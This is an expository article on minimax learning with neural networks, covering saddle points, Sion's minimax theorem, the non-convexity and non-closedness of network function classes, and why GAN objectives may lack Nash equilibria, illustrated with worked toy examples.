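# Saddle points and realizability assumptions in minimax learning with neural networks

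## Two-player objectives, saddle points and restricted classes

Minimax learning trains a model through a game between two players. The primal player chooses a function f to minimize a number L(f,g), while the dual player chooses a function g to maximize it. The practitioner wants f, which might be a demand curve or an image generator. The function g is a test function or multiplier that exposes the errors of f. Both functions are often neural networks. In the best-known case, the generative adversarial network of 2014, f produces artificial samples and g is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

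A natural candidate for the solution of such a contest is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Some contests have a saddle point when the players can choose any function, but not when they are restricted to the functions that a particular network can compute.

### Half a square as a maximum

Many of these contests start out as ordinary minimisation problems. The conversion rests on an identity that holds for every real number a:

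a²/2 = max over g of (g·a − g²/2)

This holds because the bracket equals a²/2 − (g − a)²/2, which is largest at g = a. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the same maximum to illustrate how an optimal value changes with a parameter. The identity is also the simplest case of convex conjugation. Any reasonably well-behaved convex function ℓ has a convex conjugate ℓ* with ℓ(v) = max over u of (u·v − ℓ*(u)), and the function v²/2 is its own conjugate.

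On the left of the identity a appears squared, and on the right it appears only to the first power. This looks like a small gain until a is an average that nobody can observe directly. Take an economist who wants the demand curve f linking the price X of a good to the quantity Y that people buy. Plain regression of Y on X fails, because whatever shifts demand also shifts the price. Suppose that a third variable Z, such as the weather where the crop grows, moves the price without touching demand. Then the correct f has errors Y − f(X) that average to zero at every value of Z, and the economist would like to minimise

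J(f) = ½ E[ (E[Y − f(X) | Z])² ]

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given the value of Z". The inner average sits inside a square, and the data usually hold a single observation for each value of Z. Squaring that single error does not help. Its average is the wanted square plus the variance of the error given Z, and since the variance also depends on f, minimising the sum leads straight back to plain regression.

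With the identity, the square at each value z becomes a maximum over a number g(z), and one number for every z amounts to a function g. Dai, He and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Conditional Distributions via Dual Embeddings*, prove the step that this needs, which they call the interchangeability principle: the average of the separate maxima equals the maximum, over all functions g, of the average. So

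J(f) = max over g of E[ g(Z)·(Y − f(X)) − g(Z)²/2 ]

Every term is now an average over the data, and one observation per value of Z is enough. The dual player's best reply to a given f is g(z) = E[Y − f(X) | Z = z], the average error that f makes at z. In *A Mean-Field Analysis of Neural Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Functional Minimax Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive the same objective for a family of equations. One member is policy evaluation in reinforcement learning, where f(s) predicts the discounted sum of future rewards from state s. The error is then r + γf(s′) − f(s), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below one.

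The principle holds when the dual player can choose any function of z. If the player is restricted to a smaller class, the maximum can be less than J(f).

### A price on a constraint

A contest also arises when a minimisation problem carries a constraint. Rawat's example is to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1, whose answer is plainly x = 1. Attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and let the dual player set it:

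L(x,λ) = x² + λ(1 − x)

If the primal player picks an x below 1, the dual player can make L arbitrarily large by raising λ. If x is 1 or more, the dual player can do no better than λ = 0, which gives x². Minimising the worst case over x therefore reproduces the constrained problem. For a fixed λ, the primal player's best choice is x = λ/2, which gives the value λ − λ²/4. This value peaks at λ = 2, where it equals 1, the optimal value of the constrained problem. At x = 1 and λ = 2, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, because L(1,λ) equals 1 for every λ and L(x,2) = (x − 1)² + 1 is never below 1. The multiplier 2 is also the rate at which the optimal value would fall if the constraint were relaxed slightly.

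### Values, gaps and approximate saddle points

If the primal player has to commit first and the dual player replies, the outcome is the minimax value, inf over f of sup over g of L(f,g). If the dual player commits first, it is the maximin value, sup over g of inf over f of L(f,g). (Inf and sup stand in for minimum and maximum where no choice may actually reach the extreme.) The maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, a fact called weak duality. For any particular f′ and g′,

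inf over f of L(f,g′) ≤ L(f′,g′) ≤ sup over g of L(f′,g).

The left end does not depend on f′ and the right end does not depend on g′, so the inequality still holds after taking the sup over g′ on the left and the inf over f′ on the right. The difference between the two values is the duality gap, which measures the advantage of moving second.

A saddle point is a pair (f*, g*) with

L(f*, g) ≤ L(f*, g*) ≤ L(f, g*) for every f and g.

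A saddle point (f*, g*) is a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. At such a pair the minimax value is at most L(f*, g*) and the maximin value is at least L(f*, g*), so by weak duality the gap between them is zero. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves that a saddle point exists if and only if the two values are equal and each player has a choice that attains them. It follows that all saddle points of a game share one value, and that the f of one saddle point and the g of another also form a saddle point.

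Either requirement for a saddle point can fail. Let L(x,y) = (x − y)², with x and y between −1 and 1. The primal player wants to match y and the dual player wants to get away from x, so whoever moves second has the advantage. The minimax value is 1, reached when the primal player chooses 0 and the dual player chooses −1 or 1. The maximin value is 0, so no saddle point exists. If instead L(x,y) = xy, with x and y above 0 and at most 1, the two values are both 0, but there is still no saddle point because the primal player can approach 0 but not choose it. Convexity, concavity and compactness conditions like those in Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem rule out both failures.

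Computers can find saddle points only to finite precision, so most theorems about training concern an approximate saddle point, a pair from which neither player can gain more than some small ε by moving alone. A natural measure for a pair (f′, g′) is the sum of the two players' possible gains, sup over g of L(f′,g) minus inf over f of L(f,g′). If the sum is at most ε, the pair is an ε-approximate saddle point, and an ε-approximate saddle point has a sum of at most 2ε. Optimisation texts, including *Online Learning*, call this sum the duality gap of the pair, which is easy to confuse with the duality gap of the game. The game xy has ε-approximate saddle points close to (0,0) for every ε > 0. The game (x − y)² has none with ε below ½, because the sum of gains is never less than the duality gap of the game, which is 1 here, so at every pair at least one player could gain ½ or more. At x = 0,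 y = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, each player could gain exactly ½.

When the sum of gains is small, the players could win little more, but the pair can still be far from a saddle point if the objective is nearly flat. *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Saddle Point Problems* (2019) shows that the sum also bounds the squared distance to the saddle point when L curves at least as strongly as some fixed quadratic, upward in the primal choice and downward in the dual one.

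### A game that fits on one line

The demand-curve objective shrinks to a toy if Y is always 1 and there is nothing for f and g to depend on, so that each is a single real number:

L(f,g) = g(1 − f) − g²/2

For a fixed f, the dual player's best reply is g = 1 − f, which gives L = (1 − f)²/2. The primal player minimizes this at f = 1, so the minimax value is 0. For a fixed g, L is linear in f with slope −g, so the primal player can drive it to minus infinity unless g = 0. The dual player must therefore choose g = 0, and the maximin value is also 0. The point f = 1, g = 0 is a saddle point because L(1,g) = −g²/2 is at most 0 for every g, and L(f,0) = 0 for every f.

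Once g = 0, the objective is the same for every value of f. The saddle point is at f = 1 only because the dual player would change g in response to any other f. The saddle point in Zhu and colleagues has the same form, but with functions, where f is the solution of the equation and g is the zero function. Adding a penalty on the primal player's complexity shifts the saddle point. In the toy example, adding 0.1·f² moves it to f ≈ 0.83, g ≈ 0.17, where g is nonzero because some error remains.

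### Weights, functions and the other kind of saddle point

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting θ of the weights yields a function f_θ from inputs to outputs, and different settings can yield the same function. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains, for example, that swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not the function. The objective L depends on the weights only through the functions they yield. A restricted class is the set of functions a player may choose from, such as all f_θ that one architecture can produce.

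An objective that is convex in a function need not be convex in the weights of the network that computes the function. Suppose the toy's f is a two-layer network with one unit in each layer and an input fixed at 1, so that f = ab for weights a and b. After the dual player's best reply, the primal player's loss is (1 − f)²/2, which is convex in f. In the weights, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, which is not convex because it is zero at (1,1) and (−1,−1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0,0). Zhu and colleagues' objective for two-layer networks is likewise convex in the function f and concave in the function g, but neither convex nor concave in the weights. Such an objective is called hidden convex-concave.

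The point (0,0) is also a saddle point in the sense more familiar from deep learning. The slope there is zero, and the loss falls along the direction a = b and rises along a = −b. This kind of saddle point can slow training. A network that starts at a = b = 0.01 and follows the slope downhill in continuous time needs about 4.6 units of time before f reaches ½, and it makes hardly any visible progress for most of that time. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long such plateaus last in deep networks whose first r layers start with weights of small size ε. The time grows like log(1/ε) when r is 2 and like 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. With four such layers, cutting ε by a factor of ten makes the plateau last about a hundred times longer.

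On a loss surface, a single player minimizes the loss and can leave a saddle along any downhill direction. In a game, the directions in which L decreases from a saddle point belong to the dual player, who maximizes L and so has no reason to take them. The definitions also differ. Whether a point is a saddle of a loss surface depends only on the loss near that point. At a saddle point of a game, neither player can do better by switching to any alternative in their class, so whether a point qualifies depends on what the two classes contain.

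### The same objective with fewer choices

Suppose the primal player in the toy example may choose only f = 0 or f = 2, while the dual player remains free. The dual player can reach ½ against either choice, so the minimax value is ½. If the dual player commits first, the primal player can pick the f that makes g(1 − f) negative whenever g ≠ 0, so the maximin value is 0. Because the two values differ, the restricted game has no saddle point.

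If the primal player can now choose any f from 0 to ½, a saddle point exists again, at f = ½, g = ½, with value ⅛. This does not solve the original problem, whose solution is f = 1, but ½ is the closest allowed value to 1.

Restricting the dual player causes a different problem. If f is unrestricted but g can only be 0, L is always zero, so every f belongs to a saddle point, including f = 1 and f = 1,000. The correct pair is still available, but nothing in the objective distinguishes it from the others.

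Practical restrictions are milder, and their effect can sometimes be bounded. Dai and colleagues restrict the dual player to a bounded set of smooth functions. They show that, under some boundedness conditions, the primal player's excess loss is at most the sum of the players' possible gains at the computed pair plus a constant times the largest distance from any continuous function to the dual player's set. Enlarging the set reduces this distance but slows training.

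Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) warn in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that with neural networks the objective is neither convex nor concave in the weights, and a saddle point may not exist. Zhu and colleagues concede that their equation may have no solution among the networks they use. The usual remedy is to assume realizability, which means that a specified target function, such as the true demand curve, lies in the restricted class. But in the game where g = 0 is the only dual choice, the saddle points fail to identify the target f = 1 even though it lies in the primal player's class. For any restricted game, whether a saddle point exists and whether it solves the original problem therefore need to be established separately.

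## The conditions that guarantee a saddle point, and which ones networks break

The oldest guarantee of a saddle point applies to players who may choose at random. In matching pennies, each player shows heads (+1) or tails (−1), and the objective is L(x,y) = xy. The dual player wants the coins to match and the primal player wants them to differ, so whoever moves second wins. The minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is −1. If each player instead chooses a probability of heads, and L is the average payoff, then (½, ½) is a saddle point, because when either player chooses ½ the average is 0 whatever the other does.

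### Von Neumann's theorem and Sion's

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a saddle point always exists when each player has finitely many options and can randomise over them. A player with n options randomises by choosing a list of n nonnegative probabilities that sum to one. The set of all such lists is a simplex (a line segment for two options, a triangle for three). The average payoff is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each player's list when the other list is fixed. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) states the result this way: a bilinear function on two finite-dimensional simplices has a saddle point.

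Sion's own theorem covers far more general sets and objectives. With the primal player's choice x written first (Sion puts the maximising player first), the hypotheses are:

- The sets X and Y of allowed choices are convex and compact.
- For every y, L(x,y) is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x.
- For every x, L(x,y) is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

The conclusion is that the minimax value equals the maximin value.

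A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. A set of functions must meet a stronger condition to be compact, which is that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a member. A function is quasi-convex if, for every number c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set. All convex functions are quasi-convex, and so are some non-convex ones, such as √|x|. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex. A lower semicontinuous function can only jump down at a point, and an upper semicontinuous function can only jump up. Continuous functions are both lower and upper semicontinuous.

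The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a number c lies strictly between the two values. Then the dual player can answer every x with a y that lifts L above c, and the primal player can answer every y with an x that brings L below c. Compactness reduces these answers to a finite list of y's and a finite list of x's. Sion then finds an average x₀ of the listed x's that gives L above c against every average of the listed y's, and an average y₀ of the listed y's that gives L below c against every average of the listed x's. So L(x₀,y₀) is both above and below c, which is impossible. The sets have to be convex because x₀ and y₀ are averages and must be legal moves.

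### Equal values are not yet a saddle point

Sion's theorem concludes only that the minimax and maximin values are equal. When both sets are compact, a saddle point also exists. The worst case sup over y of L(x,y) is lower semicontinuous in x, so it has a minimiser on a compact set. Similarly, inf over x of L(x,y) is upper semicontinuous in y and has a maximiser. Since the two values are equal, this minimiser and maximiser together form a saddle point.

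Sion also proves that the values agree when only one of the sets is compact, but then a saddle point may not exist. Let the primal player choose any x ≥ 0, let the dual player have a single option, and let L = exp(−x). Both values are 0, but no x makes exp(−x) equal to 0. Rawat gives the same example as a constrained problem. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the constraint x ≥ 0, the objective becomes exp(−x) − λx. If λ is positive, the primal player can drive this to minus infinity, so the dual player sets λ = 0, and again both values are 0 and there is no minimiser. The problem is convex and some points satisfy the constraint strictly, which is enough for the standard duality theorem to equate the two values, but the existence of a minimiser has to be assumed separately.

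The term "saddle value" can be misleading, because a game can have one without having a saddle point. *Minimax Theorems for Possibly Nonconvex Functions* (2025) follows the usual convention and uses the term for the common value of inf sup and sup inf.

The reverse failure is also possible. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) points out that if L is continuous and both sets are compact, the primal player always has a choice that attains the minimax value, and the dual player has a best reply to it. Neither requires convexity, but without it the maximin value may be lower.

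### Dropping one hypothesis at a time

**Compactness.** Suppose the primal player picks x ≥ 0 to minimize L and the dual player picks y ≥ 0 to maximize it, where L is y − x clipped to [−1, 1]. L is continuous and monotone in each variable, so it is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave in each. Whoever moves second can pick a number larger by one, so the minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is −1. If x is capped at 10, the dual player can guarantee a payoff of 1 in either order by picking 11. The two values then agree, because one compact set is enough when the other conditions hold.

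**Curvature of the objective.** The game (x − y)² on [−1, 1], with minimax value 1 and maximin value 0, is convex in x but fails the requirement that it be concave in y, the dual player's variable. Jiang and Chen's *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks* gives an example that fails on the primal side, −x² + 5xy − y² on the same interval, which is concave in both variables. If the primal player moves first, it chooses x = 0 and the value is 0. If the dual player moves first, its best choice is y = 0, and the primal player then chooses either endpoint, giving −1. When both intervals are shrunk to [−δ, δ], the gap is δ², which is still positive, so the origin is not even a local saddle point, meaning a pair that neither player can improve on by a small move.

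**Convexity of the sets.** Matching pennies without randomising meets every condition except this one, and it has no saddle point. The sets {−1, +1} are compact and the payoff xy is linear in each variable. Replacing each set with the interval [−1, 1] produces a saddle point at (0, 0).

**Semicontinuity.** In Sion's example, the primal player picks x and the dual player picks y, both from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if x = 0 and y < ½, or if x = 1 and y ≥ ½, and it is 1 otherwise. If the dual player goes first, the primal player sees y and picks the endpoint that makes the payoff 0, so the maximin value is 0. If the primal player goes first, the dual player can always pick a y that makes the payoff 1, so the minimax value is 1. The game violates only upper semicontinuity in y, because at x = 1 the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as y reaches ½.

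Networks rarely violate the continuity hypothesis. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, show that the function a network computes varies continuously with its weights if the activation function (the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit) is continuous. The other three hypotheses are more likely to fail.

### Weights without a bound

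A network's weights can usually be any real numbers, so the set of weights is not compact. The resulting failure looks much like exp(−x). Suppose that the target is a step function h, equal to 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The primal player has a network with a single weight a, which computes f(x) = σ(ax), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid. The dual player may choose any function g with finite average square, and the objective is the half-square game

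L(f,g) = E[ g·(h − f) − g²/2 ].

After the dual player's best reply, the loss is ½E[(h − f)²], which is about 0.1/a for large a. It tends to 0 as a grows but never reaches 0, because σ(ax) is continuous and h is not. The maximin value is also 0, since the dual player can choose g = 0. The minimax and maximin values are therefore equal, but there is no saddle point because no a attains the minimax value.

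Petersen and colleagues prove that, for every activation function in practical use, the functions that one fixed architecture can compute do not form a closed set when distance is the average error, so some functions outside the set are limits of functions inside it. When distance is the largest error over all inputs, the same holds for the common activation functions except the ReLU, max(0,t), and its parametric variant. They prove that the set is closed for two-layer ReLU networks and conjecture that it is closed for deeper ones. Whenever a target has no best approximation in the class, any sequence of networks that approaches the smallest possible error must have weights that grow without bound. They show that this also happens to networks fitted to samples, as the number of samples increases. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion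 for distances that also count errors in the derivatives.

Capping the weights fixes this problem. Petersen and colleagues show that with bounded weights the set of computable functions is compact, so continuous losses have minimisers. In the step example, capping a at 100 also gives a saddle point, at a = 100, with a value of about 0.001. However, the solution then depends on the cap.

### Curvature in the weights

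*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) checks Sion's hypotheses for games between networks. It treats unbounded weights as the minor problem, for the reason just given, and the shape of the objective as the intrinsic one. The loss (1 − ab)²/2 of the earlier two-weight network fails even Sion's weaker requirement of quasi-convexity, because it is zero at (1,1) and (−1,−1) but 1/2 at their midpoint.

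L generally fails to be quasi-convex in a network's weights because hidden units are interchangeable. Suppose the weights θ of a two-layer network with m hidden units minimise L for some fixed g. Reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so every reordering of θ is also a minimiser. If L were quasi-convex in the weights, the average of all these reorderings would be a minimiser too. But in that average all m units are identical, so a single unit could compute the same function. Quasi-convexity would therefore mean that a network with one hidden unit does as well as a network with m.

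An obvious response is to stop treating the weights as the player's choice and to treat the function as the choice instead. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, write a hidden convex-concave game in the form

min over θ, max over φ of L(F(θ), G(φ)),

where the smooth maps F and G turn weights into outputs and L is convex-concave in those outputs. They count a pair of weights as a solution if its outputs form a saddle point of L. The half-square objectives have this structure, and so do many games between generators and discriminators.

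Treating L as a function of the functions the network can compute, instead of its weights, makes L convex-concave. Sion's theorem also requires the set L is defined on to be convex. The set of all weight vectors is convex, but the set of functions the network can compute may not be.

### Averages that leave the class

The set of functions that a fixed-size network can compute is usually not convex. Consider ReLU networks with one input and one hidden unit, which compute functions of the form c·max(0, ax + b) + d. Two of them are max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and their average is |x|/2. Every one-unit network is monotone (it never rises in one place and falls in another), while |x|/2 falls and then rises. On [−1, 1], any monotone function differs from |x|/2 by at least ¼ somewhere. A network with two hidden units can compute this average exactly, but the two-unit class contains other pairs of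 networks whose averages need more than two units.

Petersen and colleagues prove that for any architecture with at least one hidden layer, the class can be convex only if the activation function is a polynomial. They assume that the activation function is locally Lipschitz, which rules out arbitrarily steep slopes and holds for all the usual choices. The proof uses the class's centres, which are the members whose averages with every other member stay in the class. In a convex class, every member is a centre. The class has at most as many linearly independent centres as the network has parameters. But unless the activation function is a polynomial, the class contains infinitely many linearly independent functions, so it cannot be convex. With a polynomial activation function, the class is sometimes convex. For one input, N hidden units and the activation function x^m, it is convex exactly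 when N is at least m.

If the weights are unbounded, an average of networks can also be far from every network in the class. Multiplying the two ReLU functions above by 1,000 only changes an output weight, but the nearest one-unit network then misses their average by 250. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that for common activation functions, including the ReLU and the sigmoid, and for any tolerance ε, some average of networks lies at least ε away from every network of the same architecture. Gidel and colleagues can still call network classes "almost convex" because they let the network grow. One larger network can compute the average of several small ones, and their approximate minimax theorem is based on this fact.

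A hidden convex-concave objective does not by itself guarantee a saddle point, and published theorems that start from such objectives rely on further assumptions. Flokas and colleagues note that even a convex-concave L may have no saddle point on an unbounded domain, and they assume that it has one. They also give each output its own weights. Each output then ranges over an interval independently of the others, so the reachable outputs form a box, which is convex. In an ordinary network, a single weight affects the outputs at many inputs, so the set of reachable outputs need not be convex.

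Making a network very wide can also restore convexity. If L depends on f only through its values at n training inputs, and the network is wide enough to produce any n values, the reachable outputs fill all of n-dimensional space, which is convex but not compact. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, warn that saddle points may not exist when the players are networks, and they prove convergence for two-layer networks whose width grows roughly with the cube of the number of training examples. They also assume that L is strongly convex in one player's outputs and strongly concave in the other's (at least as curved as some fixed quadratic), which makes up for the lack of compactness.

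### Two players on a circle

The following game has compact sets, a smooth payoff and a hidden objective that is bilinear, and it still has no saddle point. Each player chooses a point on the unit circle, the primal player at angle θ and the dual player at angle φ. The payoff is the inner product of the two points:

L(θ,φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ).

One can think of each player as a tiny network with one weight, the angle, and two outputs that always have total length 1.

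If the primal player commits to θ, the dual player copies it and gets cos 0 = 1. This happens for every θ, so the minimax value is 1. If the dual player commits to φ, the primal player moves to the opposite point, φ + π, and the payoff is −1. The maximin value is therefore −1, and the duality gap is 2. Every choice is optimal for the player who goes first, so the gap is not due to a failure to attain the optimum.

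The game has no close approximation to a saddle point either. At any pair (θ,φ), the dual player could gain 1 − cos(θ − φ) by moving alone, and the primal player could gain 1 + cos(θ − φ). These gains add up to 2, so at least one player can gain 1 or more. The larger gain is smallest when θ and φ are a right angle apart, where each player could gain exactly 1.

There is no local saddle point either. At one, both slopes would have to vanish, and the payoff would have to curve upward (or at least not downward) in θ and downward (or at least not upward) in φ. The derivatives are

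∂L/∂θ = −sin(θ − φ), ∂L/∂φ = sin(θ − φ),

∂²L/∂θ² = ∂²L/∂φ² = −cos(θ − φ).

The slopes vanish only when the points coincide or are opposite. When they coincide, both second derivatives are −1. The dual player cannot raise the payoff with a small step, but the primal player can lower it by stepping either way. When the points are opposite, both second derivatives are +1, and the dual player can raise the payoff by stepping either way. The two second derivatives are always equal because the payoff depends only on the difference between the angles, so they never have the opposite signs that a local saddle point would need here. Jin and colleagues use sin(x + y), which is the same game with x = θ + π/2 and y = −φ, to prove that a smooth function may have no saddle point, local or global.

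If both players can instead choose any point in the full disc (the circle and its interior), a saddle point exists by Sion's theorem, because the disc is convex and compact and the inner product is bilinear. The saddle point is the pair of centres, (0,0), since the inner product with the zero vector is 0 whatever the other player does. It is the only one, because if either player leaves the centre, the opponent can get a payoff better than 0. The circle omits the centre, and restricting just one player to the circle leaves a gap of 1.

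The centre is the average of any two opposite points on the circle, so a player who chooses θ or θ + π with equal probability gets an average payoff of 0 against every reply. Matching pennies is the one-dimensional version, where the only points at distance 1 from the origin are −1 and +1.

Could one point on the circle stand in for the missing average? Sion's paper includes a theorem due to Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan in which the sets need not be convex. The primal player only needs, for any two choices x₁ and x₂ and any t between 0 and 1, some allowed x with

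L(x,y) ≤ t·L(x₁,y) + (1 − t)·L(x₂,y) for every y at once,

and the dual player needs the mirror image. If one player's set is also compact and the payoff is suitably semicontinuous in that player's choice, the two values agree. On the circle this condition fails as well. With t = ½ and two opposite points, the right-hand side is 0 for every φ, but any single point θ gives 1 when the dual player copies it.

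Convexity is sufficient for a saddle point here but not necessary. If each player can choose only a point on the circle or its centre, the sets are still not convex, but (0,0) is a saddle point.

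## Generator and discriminator games without a saddle point

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the primal player is a generator G, which turns random noise Z into an artificial sample G(Z), and the dual player is a discriminator D, which gives every sample a score. In the original version the score is an estimated probability that the sample is real, and the objective is

L(G,D) = E[log D(X)] + E[log(1 − D(G(Z)))],

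where X is a real sample. Write p for the density of the real data and q for the density of the generator's output. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The objective then equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between p and q that is zero only when they are equal.

Later versions measure the difference in other ways. A Wasserstein GAN has the objective

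L(G,D) = E[D(X)] − E[D(G(Z))],

where D must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. The maximum over D is the Wasserstein distance between p and q. If the two distributions were heaps of sand, it would be the distance that the average grain travels when someone reshapes one heap into the other as economically as possible.

Both objectives are linear in q for a fixed D and concave in D for a fixed q, so they are hidden convex-concave. As in the circle game, the set of choices may not be convex. For example, a generator that can produce only normal distributions has a non-convex class, because an equal mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal.

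### When the generator can match the data

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) starts from the well-known result that if some generator G* reproduces the data distribution exactly, then G* and a constant discriminator form a saddle point. In the Wasserstein game, every discriminator gets E[D(X)] − E[D(X)] = 0 against G*, so the discriminator cannot gain by switching. If the discriminator always outputs c, every generator gets c − c = 0, so the generator cannot gain either. In the original GAN, the constant is ½ and the value of the game is −log 4.

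The realizability assumption here is that the generator's class contains the data distribution. Every generator gets the same payoff against a constant discriminator, just as every choice of the primal player did against g = 0 in the toy demand-curve game.

Farnia and Ozdaglar doubt that this saddle point matters much in practice. A GAN trains on a finite set of samples, so its target distribution is the training set, and a generator that matched it would only reproduce the training images. Designers also constrain their generators, for instance with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments, the estimated divergence never reached zero.

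### A generator that is too narrow

Their main theorem covers games in which the data are normally distributed and no generator in the class spreads its output widely enough. The one-dimensional Wasserstein case can be worked by hand. Let the data follow N(0,σ²) with σ = 2, let the noise Z be standard normal, and let the generator be G(z) = wz + u with |w| at most 1. Its output can have any mean u, but its standard deviation |w| is at most half that of the data.

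In one dimension, matching the points of two distributions in order minimizes the average distance they must move, so the Wasserstein distance is E|(2 − |w|)Z − u|. Its minimum is E|Z| = √(2/π), or about 0.80, at |w| = 1 and u = 0.

The best discriminator against this generator is D(x) = |x|, which has a value of E|2Z| − E|Z| ≈ 1.60 − 0.80 = 0.80. No discriminator has a higher value, because D(2z) − D(z) is at most |z| for every z. Only |x| plus a constant reaches that bound for every z, so no other discriminator is optimal.

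The generator in a saddle point must attain the minimax value, so |w| = 1, u = 0 and D(x) = |x| are the only candidates. Now hold this discriminator fixed. The objective becomes

L = E|X| − E|wZ + u| ≈ 1.60 − E|wZ + u|,

and the generator can lower it by moving u away from zero in either direction. With w = 1, the numbers are:

| Shift u | Objective against the fixed discriminator \|x\| | Actual distance to the data |
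|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 2.02 |
| 10 | −8.40 | 10.00 |

Real points lie farther from zero on average than generated ones, so the discriminator gives high scores to distant points. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can gain without limit by shifting all its samples to one side, even as the samples get steadily worse. A discriminator that was free to respond would tilt its scores toward the other side and wipe out the gain.

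The size of the duality gap follows from an averaging argument. Suppose that the discriminator commits first to some D. If the generator set w = 1 and drew u at random from N(0,3), then Z + u would have variance 4 and match the data exactly, so the objective would average zero. Some particular u must then give zero or less. Since a constant D guarantees zero, the maximin value is 0, and the gap is the full 0.80. At every pair of choices, at least one player could gain 0.40 or more. (A larger generator could draw the shift itself from part of its noise, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for mixtures of generators in general.)

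For other values of σ above 1, the same calculation gives a duality gap of about 0.80·(σ − 1). In this game, the gap equals the misspecification, which is the distance from the data to the best generator. At σ = 1.01 there is still no saddle point, but the best generator and a constant discriminator nearly form one, because the generator cannot gain against a constant and the discriminator could gain only 0.008.

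The problem remains even if the shift u must stay between −1 and 1. The best generator and its only good reply are the same as before, and the generator can still gain 0.37 by moving u to 1. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove the stronger result that every generator in the class has the same problem. Because the data are more spread out than the output, p exceeds q everywhere except on one interval. They show that some best discriminator falls with slope −1 to the left of that interval, rises with slope 1 to the right, and is convex throughout. With that discriminator fixed, the objective is concave in u and not constant, so it has no minimum in u, not even a local one.

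### A generator that is too wide

Now let σ = ½ and require |w| to be at least 1. The data are again out of reach, this time because the generator spreads too widely. The best generator again has |w| = 1 and u = 0, at a distance of about 0.40. The best discriminator is now −|x|, since real points lie closer to zero. Against it, the objective is

L = E|wZ + u| − E|X|,

which the generator wants to make small. Shifting the output increases E|wZ + u|, and so does widening it. The generator is already as concentrated around zero as its class allows, so it stays where it is, and the pair is a saddle point with value 0.40. Randomising over generators would not help either, since a mixture of distributions that are all too wide is still too wide.

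Realizability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a saddle point in these games. Both examples are misspecified, but they differ in which points the discriminator's reply favours. When the generator is too narrow, the reply favours points that the generator can reach by shifting away from the data. When the generator is too wide, the reply favours the centre of the data. The saddle point in this second case has a non-constant discriminator, unlike those in the realizable case.

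### The original GAN and other versions

The theorem also holds for the original GAN in any number of dimensions, provided that the noise has as many dimensions as the data and the discriminator is unrestricted. The failure has the same cause. With σ = 2, w = 1 and u = 0, the best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.33 that a sample at 0 is real and 0.94 that a sample at 3 is real. If this discriminator is held fixed, the generator should again move its output outwards.

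Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for f-GANs, a family of objectives that each measure the difference between p and q with a convex function f. They assume that t²f″(t) never decreases as t grows. The original GAN meets this condition because its expression is t/(t + 1), which increases. They note that the condition holds for all the f-GANs in the paper that introduced the family.

A third version weights the probability moved by the squared distance it travels. The best discriminators are then quadratic, and the game has no local saddle point even if the discriminator is restricted to quadratic functions. The failure therefore occurs even when the discriminator has only a few parameters. As with the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN, a saddle point does exist when the generator is too wide.

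All these theorems concern linear generators and normally distributed data. They prove that standard GAN objectives can lack a saddle point, but they don't establish how often this happens with deep networks and images.

### Freezing a trained discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether GANs built from deep networks reach a saddle point in training. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Two were Wasserstein GANs, one limiting the discriminator's slope by clipping its weights and the other by penalising steep slopes. The third was the original GAN with spectral normalisation. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a saddle point, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's objective. In all six runs, the objective fell quickly from the start,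 and the generated pictures lost their quality completely.

The fall in the objective is good evidence that none of the trained pairs was a saddle point, but it does not prove that these games have no saddle point, because training might have missed one. Suppose training on the toy demand-curve game, g(1 − f) − g²/2, stopped at f = 1 and g = 0.01, very close to the saddle point. With g frozen, the primal player could still lower the objective without limit by raising f. Almost every point near this saddle point therefore fails the test, though the objective would fall slowly there.

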